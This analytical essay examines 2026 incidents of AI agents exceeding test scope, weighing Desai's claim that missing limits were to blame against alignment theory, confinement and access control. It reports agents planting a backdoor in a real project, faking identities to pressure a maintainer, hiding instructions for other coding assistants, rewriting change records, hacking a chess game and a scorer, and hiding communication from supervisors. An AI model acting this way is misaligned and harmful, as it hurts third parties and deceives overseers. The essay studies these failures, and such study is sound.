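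A choice Anthropic made during training may be part of the cause. It had made two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The other did not get this practice and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version because staff found it much more usable. The company now thinks that removing the practice tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. Desai could fairly call this a limit that a company left out, though it was missing from the training rather than the instructions, so no tester could have restored it by writing a clearer prompt.

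### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gives models open access to the internet in its tests and turns off some safety filters, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. The institute reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

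In the worst run, the model spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor in an open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. When challenged, it rewrote the record of its changes. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that the institute has found no resulting harm.

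Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The summary of *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also describes "severe overreach". The British case is more dishonest than Anthropic's own four, since fake supporters and a rewritten record are hard to describe as anything but attempts to deceive.

The testers made mistakes here too. Cyber Daily reports that they set up the task wrongly, leaving it with no apparent solution, and did not tell the models to avoid tricking people. They also did not tell the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute admits that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

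Its explanation for the missing instruction is that it had been "not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. The mistake is understandable, since people rarely think to forbid what they already expect a model not to do. But it shows how a developer's efforts to give a model good values can lead users to leave out the limits that Desai wants.

### Replaying the attack with better information

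The institute's August report left unclear how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets were real people, as Willison noted at the time. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute designed an experiment to find out. When an agent on a long task runs out of room for its history, it writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code, then edited the summary.

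The researchers first replaced words in the summary, such as "persona", that wrongly suggested the maintainer was invented. Then they added up to 16 corrections, including that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainer was outside the exercise's authorised targets. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no corrections to all 16, and counted a replay as an attack if the model carried out, attempted or prepared one.

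Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay that included all 16 corrections. Yet when the researchers stopped to ask it directly, about four corrections were usually enough for it to say that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

They then added a section headed with an order not to attack, which also repeated that the maintainer was a real outsider and told the model to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, but the order worked in the other 22, after 16 factual corrections had achieved nothing. With so few replays, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

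Anthropic had found something similar when it replayed its own incident and reminded Mythos 5 that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder it never stopped. Some runs lasted more than a thousand turns, so a model that has already started on a harmful plan may need the same instruction many times.

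An instruction at the very start might keep the model from forming such a plan. In the institute's larger test, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges with a specified target. In the two sample tasks they print, the opening message lists the networks that are in scope and some that are not. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. However, neither message expressly rules out the public internet, and the general instructions tell the model not to give up if its first approach fails. A careful person would infer that any network not on the permitted list is off limits, but the testers could have said so.

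### What a missing instruction does not explain

People made errors in these tests, and correcting them would have prevented much of the harm. Two cases support Desai's argument: Opus 4.7 left the company alone when the operator told it to, and the internal research model quit when it could.

Missing information does not explain Mythos 5's behaviour so easily. In the replays, the relevant facts were available to it, including that the maintainer was outside its authorised targets. It could state that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which is a more demanding standard than whether it obeys written limits.

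Desai could reply that software with a fixed objective behaves this way. If the agent's goal is to find a flag and doesn't include the maintainer's interests, then knowing that the maintainer is real changes nothing. That is a fair description of Mythos 5, and probably a better one than "rogue". But it makes the problem harder to fix, because the agent may behave the same way even after a tester adds the missing facts, and even the missing limit.

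A less sinister possible explanation for the gap between the model's answers and its actions is that it often didn't consider harm until somebody asked. The models that attacked in the replays reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11–57% of their attacks, depending on the model. If that were the whole problem, a tester could address it by occasionally interrupting an agent to ask whether it was about to hurt anyone. This would probably not be enough for Mythos 5, which rarely changed course in Anthropic's experiment even after admitting a risk and having to explain itself.

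Mythos 5's explanations were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for Claude, as if only a simulated maintainer would use an AI coding assistant. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake, although it really was 2026. A model that was merely confused would probably make some mistakes in the other direction.

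Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in replays where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

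### Artificial replays and newer models

The replays took place in a simulation, so a model that called its surroundings fake was right, and what it did in that belief does not show that it would do the same in a real setting. The edited summaries were also artificial because they warned the model to leave the maintainer alone while still listing parts of the attack among its next steps. A person given such contradictory notes might also follow the wrong part.

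These objections are reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts, but they don't justify dismissing the behaviour. Mythos 5 had already attacked a real maintainer on the internet before anyone simulated the attack. A model that acts freely whenever the world seems fake is also dangerous if it can't reliably tell what is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, which was real work.

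A better reply on the companies' behalf is that later models improved. The institute's larger test and a hacking scenario that Anthropic built to recreate the incidents give the following rates:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK institute) | Took at least one severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
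| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

Both tests show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but the amount of remaining misbehaviour differs so much between them that Opus 5 looks almost safe in one and alarming in the other. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Neither figure measures how often the model would do such things in ordinary work.

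XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models considered this much more often, so their behavior may have improved only in tests.

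Anthropic has some evidence that training helps, though it again comes from simulated scenarios. The company took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more of the practice tasks that reward a model for respecting limits. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where higher is worse, compared with about 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. It is harder to tell how well such training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

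The institute found the opposite trend among OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is difficult to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated. GPT-5.5's 0% is only limited reassurance, because the main reason it gave for holding back was that an attack would run into practical obstacles, and a more capable model may find a way around them.

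## Whether computer science has solved the fixed-objective problem

An agent with a fixed objective may attack someone it knows is real because its goal does not include that person's interests. Desai is right that computer scientists have recognised this behaviour for decades. The essay's original subtitle implied that they also know how to prevent it, which is much less clear.

### Warnings since 1960

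Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, stated the problem in a 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it is running had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples, much like the plot of the 1983 film *WarGames*, was a computer that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice the country's survival.

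Wiener's warning applies to machines that people cannot interfere with in time. It can apply even when a company is able to shut down its agents because, as Wiener pointed out, machines act faster than people do. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it was over.

Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People fully specify an objective and build a machine that pursues it. Russell and Norvig explain that this approach breaks down outside the laboratory, where a bad objective has consequences before anyone corrects it. In a laboratory, researchers can reset the system, correct the objective and try again.

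Desai and Riedl repeat the textbook's chess example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. A chess program that perceives only the board can win only by playing chess, but one that can reason and act more widely might try to win by distracting its opponent, making illegal moves or grabbing extra computing power. It would still be pursuing the objective its programmers gave it.

Researchers have since observed this in language models. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs. Ward (2026) recounts the experiment in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* and observes that nothing had malfunctioned.

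### The standard model in numbers

In the standard model, an agent chooses the action *a* that maximises E[U(a)]. The utility, U, is a number for how good an outcome is according to the objective. E is the expected value, the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a test gives an agent 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent can work out the answer honestly, which succeeds 30% of the time, or break into a server and take the answer key, which succeeds 99% of the time.

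- Honest work: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30
- Taking the key: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The agent takes the key. It needs no hostility to do this, only a goal that counts right answers and nothing else.

The obvious remedy is a penalty. If the agent loses *p* points for taking the key, taking it is worth 0.99 − *p*, which is less than 0.30 when *p* is above 0.69. A penalty of 0.70 therefore makes the agent honest.

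But the penalty works only if somebody measures the harm. If the testers detect the theft one time in ten, the agent expects to lose only a tenth of *p*, so *p* has to be above 6.9. If they never detect it, no penalty is large enough. The agent also gains by making detection less likely, and OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scorer.

The testers could instead forbid the agent to take the key. The agent then picks the best of its remaining options. If altering the scoring program works 95% of the time, that option is worth 0.95, and the agent chooses it. If the testers forbid this too, the agent might get the answers from another agent. Honest work becomes the best option only when the testers have thought of and forbidden every dishonest option worth more than 0.30.

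Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, so the penalty for taking the key must be higher, above 0.99. Giving the agent some credit for returning an impossible task unsolved would lower the penalty needed. With a credit of 0.29, a penalty just above 0.70 is enough, and the agent still attempts tasks it has a 30% chance of solving. With a credit of 0.31, it gives up on those too. A developer who rewards stopping therefore has to set the credit carefully, or the agent will be safe but give up too easily. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos 5, and its staff preferred the version that had not practised accepting failure.

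### Objectives that leave something out

The agent in this example causes trouble because its objective leaves out one thing, the theft. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020) examines what happens whenever an objective includes only some of the things a person values. In its model, the person always prefers more of each thing, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. A robot keeps increasing whatever its objective includes.

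Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers give the system an objective that includes only revenue and engagement.

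Suppose that revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. A person would stop there. But the system's score counts only revenue and engagement, so it is only 10 at that point. The system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, which raises its score to about 14 but reduces the total to about 14, below the initial 16.

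Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is typical. If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, everything the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If something left out were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve its score, so it would not have finished.

The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push the person's overall utility below any level, however low. First, the things left out of the objective must be able to get bad enough. Second, it must be impossible for anything the person values to rise or fall without limit while overall utility stays above a given level. Loosely, endless revenue cannot make up for endless damage to the community. The second condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete objective to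 the limit while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

In the theorem, the damage comes from pursuing an incomplete objective indefinitely without anyone changing it. Pursuing one for a limited time can help. The website improved for a while, and its designers would have been better off if the system had stopped halfway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that a person can do better by revising the objective at regular intervals, or by giving the robot an objective that accounts for the whole state of the world, such as one that discourages large changes of any kind.

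Companies can revise an agent's objective, which supports Desai's view that they could have done something. But somebody has to be watching closely enough to know what to revise, and nobody at OpenAI was doing that when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Relying on revision also means giving up on writing the right objective in advance.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective based only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. The result holds whether programmers write the objective by hand or derive it from people's ratings.

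One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would do little harm, because it would struggle to write a change that anyone would accept. A superintelligent agent could find extreme ways to score well that its designers never imagined. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from competence, and that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount makes it both safe and useful.

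This result is better evidence about where the technology could lead than about July 2026. The agent in the proof knows its environment and always finds the best plan for its objective, and OpenAI's agents were far less capable than that. But the result undermines the hope that the problem will go away as models get smarter, because a more capable agent finds more of the options that its designers forgot.

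### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's own solution, set out in *Human Compatible* (2019), is to abandon the fixed objective. The machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences, begin uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from how people behave. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues modelled this mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability that the action would help the person, which is worth 1, and a 40% probability that it would do harm, which is worth −1.

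- Acting at once: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for a person who always decides correctly: 0.6

The robot prefers to wait because the person will block the action if it is harmful and allow it if it is helpful. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, however likely the action is to be harmful, so the robot leaves its off switch alone even without a rule against disabling it.

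The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 − *e*, so the robot should act without permission once *e* is above 0.4. OpenAI's staff made this kind of mistake in June, when they saw that agents were misusing the package service and decided they did not need to stop the test.

The robot's incentive to defer also shrinks as it becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that its action is helpful, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.99. The robot would then ignore anyone who was wrong more than 1% of the time. Researchers at MIRI, which expects superintelligence to be lethal, have objected that once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it has nothing more to gain by deferring to them.

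Russell can fairly reply that a machine which has correctly learned what people want does not need an off switch, but the machine might be confident and wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that mistakes in how programmers set up the machine's beliefs can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. This is probably the most serious objection, because it brings back the original problem. Programmers now have to specify the right uncertainty about the objective instead of the objective itself.

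The person also needs to know what the robot is doing. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Russell and several colleagues found that a robot with information the person lacks may do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Such a gap in information is realistic, since OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages that their supervisors were not reading.

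Russell's proposal is still valuable because it explains why an agent should ask before doing something drastic. But it remains a research programme, because developers do not yet know how to build a language model that is uncertain in the right way, and a model that asks too often annoys its users.

### What Desai and Riedl say about specification

Desai's academic work is more cautious than the essay. Desai and Riedl write in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that as agents move out of the laboratory, "we cannot specify precise objectives", which makes misbehaviour more likely. One of their examples is a self-driving car. The passenger wants to be safe, but safety can't be the only objective, because a car that never left the garage would meet it. The passenger also cares about speed, tolls, fuel and a smooth ride, and has probably never decided how much each matters relative to the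 others.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a shorter paper for computer scientists, makes the same point about prohibitions. It says that listing all the constraints for a complex system in a complex environment is "impractical, if not impossible." Yet the essay says that people who don't specify the limits should not be surprised by what follows. A reader of both could reasonably ask how a company can be at fault for leaving out constraints when it could not practically have listed them all.

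Desai and Riedl's answer begins with how people handle the same difficulty. An employer tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and doesn't say how. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when cheaper services were available. Legally, whether that was allowed depends on what the assistant could reasonably have understood the instruction to permit, so the employer didn't need to list every acceptable courier. Given the urgency, the expensive courier was probably fine, but stealing a van would not have been, even though the employer never mentioned it.

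In software, Desai and Riedl expect value-alignment training to supply this kind of understanding, with other companies' servers as a further check. Their position is more defensible than the essay's because it doesn't require anyone to foresee everything, but it depends heavily on the training.

They were optimistic about that training. In 2025 they thought it "increasingly unlikely" that an agent with a harmless goal would find and carry out a plan that overtly harmed anyone. Their 2026 article cites a study of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, in which malicious users had prompted every malicious act. The incidents of 2026 count against this view. OpenAI's case is an imperfect test because the company had weakened its models' refusals. But the man who wanted a place in a gym class was not malicious, and his assistant still removed a stranger from the waitlist.

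Riedl and Desai did identify a weakness that turned out to matter: developers had designed value alignment mainly around the company and the user, with little attention to third parties. They warned that existing tests and training data might not be enough once agents could act in the world. Hugging Face and the software maintainer in the British test were both third parties. But Riedl and Desai were thinking mostly about online shopping, and they proposed adding loyalty to the user and openness about whom an agent represents, neither of which would have protected Hugging Face.

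### Whether the positions can be reconciled

The essay and the scholarship are easier to reconcile if "limits" means limits on an agent's methods. In *An ethicist's take*, Trumbull (2026) argues that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on whether AI systems share human goals and too little on how they may pursue them. Trumbull wants companies and policymakers to decide in advance what an agent may not treat as a tool.

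This is easier than listing every bad outcome, because one broad rule can cover cases that nobody has imagined. For example, a rule could let an agent use only the systems its task names. In the worked example, this rule forbids taking the key from a server, altering the scoring program and asking other agents for answers. In the real incidents, it would have barred agents from Hugging Face and the public package repository, even if the testers had never heard of either. The testers would have had to list only the allowed systems, which are few in a hacking test.

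The rule works better for tests than for ordinary work. Nobody can name in advance every website an agent will need for research on public spending, so a customer has to allow it much of the internet and hope it behaves sensibly there. Desai's essay is therefore mostly right about tests, where a company can write a complete list of permissions, while Desai and Riedl's articles are right about agents doing ordinary work, where no such list is possible.

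Writing a good rule also does not make an agent follow it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite an instruction to use only the vulnerability they were given. In the standard model, a rule is part of the objective, so the machine obeys it automatically, but a language model receives the rule as a sentence and may not follow it.

### Why language models fit the theory loosely

Nobody writes down a utility function for a language model. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Then, as Riedl and Desai explain, they train it on examples of preferred answers, and after that they score its responses with a second program, which has often learned to predict how people would rate them. They use each score to slightly adjust the numbers that make up the model, so that responses like the highly rated ones become more likely. The finished model has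 habits that scored well in training, but the score itself is not necessarily its goal.

Many different goals would have earned a model the same scores in training, so developers can't tell from the scores which goal it learned. Similarly, a waiter who gets bigger tips for being friendly might become a friendly person, or he might learn to be friendly only to tables that look rich. His tips would be the same either way, and his employer would find out which he had learned only by seeing him somewhere new.

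The goal of a particular job comes later, in ordinary language and often from several people. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, set out a "chain of command" that ranked the company running the service first, then the developer, then the user. But a prohibition in a prompt has no fixed value like the 0.70 penalty in the worked example. Its weight against the rest of the prompt depends on what the model learned, and nobody can look that weight up.

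Real agents therefore behave less consistently than the theory predicts. A perfect maximiser would cheat every time in the worked example, while o1-preview tried to cheat at chess in about a third of its games. One of OpenAI's agents ended its own run early because others urged it to. One can always invent a utility function that fits such behaviour afterwards, but a theory that can be adjusted to fit any behaviour doesn't predict what an agent will do.

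This looseness is partly good news. The theorems about incomplete objectives assume a machine that never stops maximising, but a language model may have learned enough ordinary decency to leave strangers alone without being told to. Marklund and colleagues say their result covers objectives derived from human ratings. That is true of an agent that maximises such an objective, but a model trained on such ratings need not be maximising anything when it runs.

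However, language models may be starting to fit the standard model more closely. Developers increasingly train them by trial and error on tasks with a score, which rewards the kind of behaviour that the standard model describes. OpenAI, for example, accidentally rewarded models for getting round obstacles. When a language model does have a bad goal, its developers have to retrain it and see whether the change holds.

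### How well alignment training carries over

If nobody can list every limit, a model has to behave well in situations its training did not cover. Anthropic researchers have published evidence that training can achieve this, but they have also warned that it often doesn't.

The encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in May. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in different ways, then tested them on fictional dilemmas in which the model could misbehave. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked much better, reducing misbehaviour on one of the tests to about zero, even though advising on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Stories about well-behaved AIs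 also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

Training on near-copies of the test, like the ban on taking the answer key, covers only the cases somebody thought of. Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour seems to cover more cases. This is the best evidence so far for Desai and Riedl's hope that training can substitute for a specification that nobody can write. But the dilemmas were fictional and the models were old, and a model that can tell fiction from reality may behave differently in each.

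Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a remark in a research plan, not an experimental result, but Lindsey is well placed to know, and Anthropic has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

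The two accounts are compatible, since some kinds of training could carry over well while most do not. A company relying on training would then need to know which kind it had used before deploying an agent, and it could not learn this from a good score on a familiar test. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, got a good score by training on near-copies of the test.

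## How far restricting access can hold an agent

A company that cannot tell how far its training will carry over to new situations can still decide what an agent can reach. An agent with no network connection cannot break into Hugging Face, whatever it is trying to do. Restricting access is the most practical form of Desai's claim because it requires neither a theory of what goes on inside the model nor a complete list of forbidden acts. Computer scientists have worked on the idea for more than fifty years. Their early papers set out good principles but also explain why these are hard to carry out.

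### Confinement and least privilege

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, for example to calculate their tax. The confinement problem is how to make sure that the program cannot pass the data to anyone else, such as its author.

The program could leak the data in obvious ways, such as saving it in a file for its owner to collect or sending a message. Other leaks are much harder to spot. If the owner receives a copy of the bill, the program can encode data in the amount it charges. It can also alternate between heavy and light work, so that another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in the machine's performance.

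The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", since even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak something. He proposed a looser rule that lets a confined program call another only if the customer trusts the second program or confines it too. OpenAI's July test broke this rule because its agents could call a package service that had its own internet connection and should not have been trusted.

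Lampson thought that designers could build a trustworthy operating system if they listed every possible channel and blocked each one. But he also thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way" to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking them can also be inefficient, since hiding a pattern in the machine's performance may mean slowing the program down. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested the more efficient approach of limiting how much information can get out.

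Lampson was worried about programs leaking secrets, while the agents of 2026 broke into other people's systems. Break-ins are probably easier to prevent than leaks. A program can leak a password very slowly by changing how hard its own computer works, if somebody outside is watching for that faint signal, but it cannot take over a company's server that way.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection. Under least privilege, every program and every user gets only the access needed for the job. Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a modern web guide, calls complete mediation "the core of access control today".

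In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but does not need to print the whole passenger list. The Australian gym's booking system let any user cancel a stranger's place because it lacked complete mediation, which means checking that every request is authorized.

So Desai is right that the principles are old. But Saltzer and Schroeder offered them as useful lessons from experience, because nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws. When experts tried to break into general-purpose systems of the time, they always found a way. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so to prove they have met it, designers must show that they anticipated every possible threat. Anyone who tries to list everything an agent must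 not do faces the same difficulty.

### An agent buys a phonograph

Desai and Riedl's argument in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* is partly a reply to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who thinks agents that can place orders "should give us pause". They answer that an agent cannot buy anything by itself, because it can only send requests through APIs to other organisations' software, which can reject them.

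In their example, a woman named Marla asks an agent called Orion to buy the best phonograph it can find for under $500. Orion chooses one for $399 plus tax from an online shop called Yangtze. The table lists the steps of the purchase and adds likely grounds for refusal at each one.

| Request | Who receives it | Possible grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Search for good phonographs | A web search service | The request is in the wrong format |
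| Look up products, prices and ratings | Each shop | The shop does not deal with this agent |
| Approve the $399 phonograph | Marla | She does not want it |
| Place the order, with her address and card details | Yangtze | Her details are missing or wrong |
| Charge the card | Marla's bank | The card is invalid or over its limit |
| Deliver the phonograph | Yangtze's warehouse and a shipping company | They cannot ship it to her address |

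Marla can add checks of her own. Her bank can email her about any purchase above $250, and her card company can alert her when somebody pays with her card details but not the card itself. Either alert gives her a chance to stop the payment. If she notices a mistake later, she can dispute the charge and get her money back through a chargeback. Shops can also turn away an agent that causes too many chargebacks, which gives the company behind it a reason to reduce the agent's errors.

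In a second example, Marla asks a different agent for any works on an obscure theory of evolution and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other, driving the cheapest copy of a rare book up to $24 million. The same thing happened to the price of a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. Marla's agent orders the rare book, but the price exceeds her credit limit, so the bank declines the purchase and the agent reports that the order failed.

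The second example is a good answer to the worry about limits that nobody specified. Marla forgot to set one, but her bank already had. However, the bank chose that limit for its own reasons, so if Marla's credit limit is $10,000, an agent can still buy her a $9,000 book.

Her $500 ceiling for the phonograph is weaker still, because neither Yangtze nor the bank knows about it. If Orion skipped her approval and ordered a $700 model, both would process the order as usual, and she would get her alert only once the purchase was under way. Desai and Riedl suggest coding spending limits into the software, which would solve this. A payment card with a $500 limit would too, even if Orion ignored all its instructions.

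Chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a payment, also work only for money. If an agent sends a private email to the wrong address, nobody can make the stranger who receives it forget what it said.

### Agents that are not confined to the interfaces on offer

The API argument assumes that an agent uses only the interfaces that people offer it. This is true of many agents. Desai and Riedl describe a weather agent whose instructions list one function, which returns the current temperature in a given city. If the model wrote a request to transfer money, nothing would happen, because the software that carries out its requests has no such function to call. Unless that software had a flaw, a smarter model would be no more dangerous.

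A command line is also an interface, but it accepts any command a person could type. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that command-line access lets OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, get round "any barriers created by limiting knowledge about other APIs". Such an agent can write its own programs, look for services nobody told it about, and send them requests their designers never expected.

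Desai and Riedl reply that the agent must still get past authentication, the checks on who is making a request. The best-known services for making automated phone calls, for instance, require an account. Such checks prevent a lot of misuse, but they usually establish only that somebody has the right password. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face accounts with login details they had found exposed online. Mythos 5 had no account with the public package repository, so it opened one with a disposable email address.

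Agents that use a web browser fall somewhere between the weather agent and OpenClaw. In March 2026 a judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from using Amazon's site. Desai and Riedl cite the case to show that sellers will want to know when an agent is visiting. It also suggests that it is hard for a seller to refuse an agent by technical means alone. The preliminary injunction covered Perplexity's use of its own browser on the site and its hiding the fact that an agent was shopping. In the phonograph example, by contrast, Yangtze knows that it is dealing with Orion.

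The API argument is therefore convincing for an agent that only shops through approved channels, but much less so for agents that write software or do research on the open internet. Those agents caused most of the trouble in 2026.

### The UK institute's hardest network

When an agent has a command line and a network connection, the security of the systems it can reach is a large part of what limits it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the best recent evidence of how much protection that security offers. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not plant a way in.

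GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. The models had only a goal and no human help. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

Three conditions made the models' job easier:

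- The institute switched off their cyber safeguards. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.
- The network had automated protection but no active defenders. Nobody was watching for an intruder or trying to throw one out.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

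The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better set-up or a bigger budget might let the models do more.

Irregular, Anthropic's partner in the misconfigured July tests, found firmer limits. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may not conflict, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the testers used different targets. The word matters because one way a model can qualify as a "Critical" cyber risk under OpenAI's criteria is by being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets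 when given only a general goal. The institute thinks its result supports that rating for both Astra models.

The institute had told the models to break in, so the test measured their ability to do so, not their inclination. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on barriers, because the network that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol did not stop its successors a few months later. A company that tests a sandbox with a current model therefore learns little about whether the sandbox will contain next year's model.

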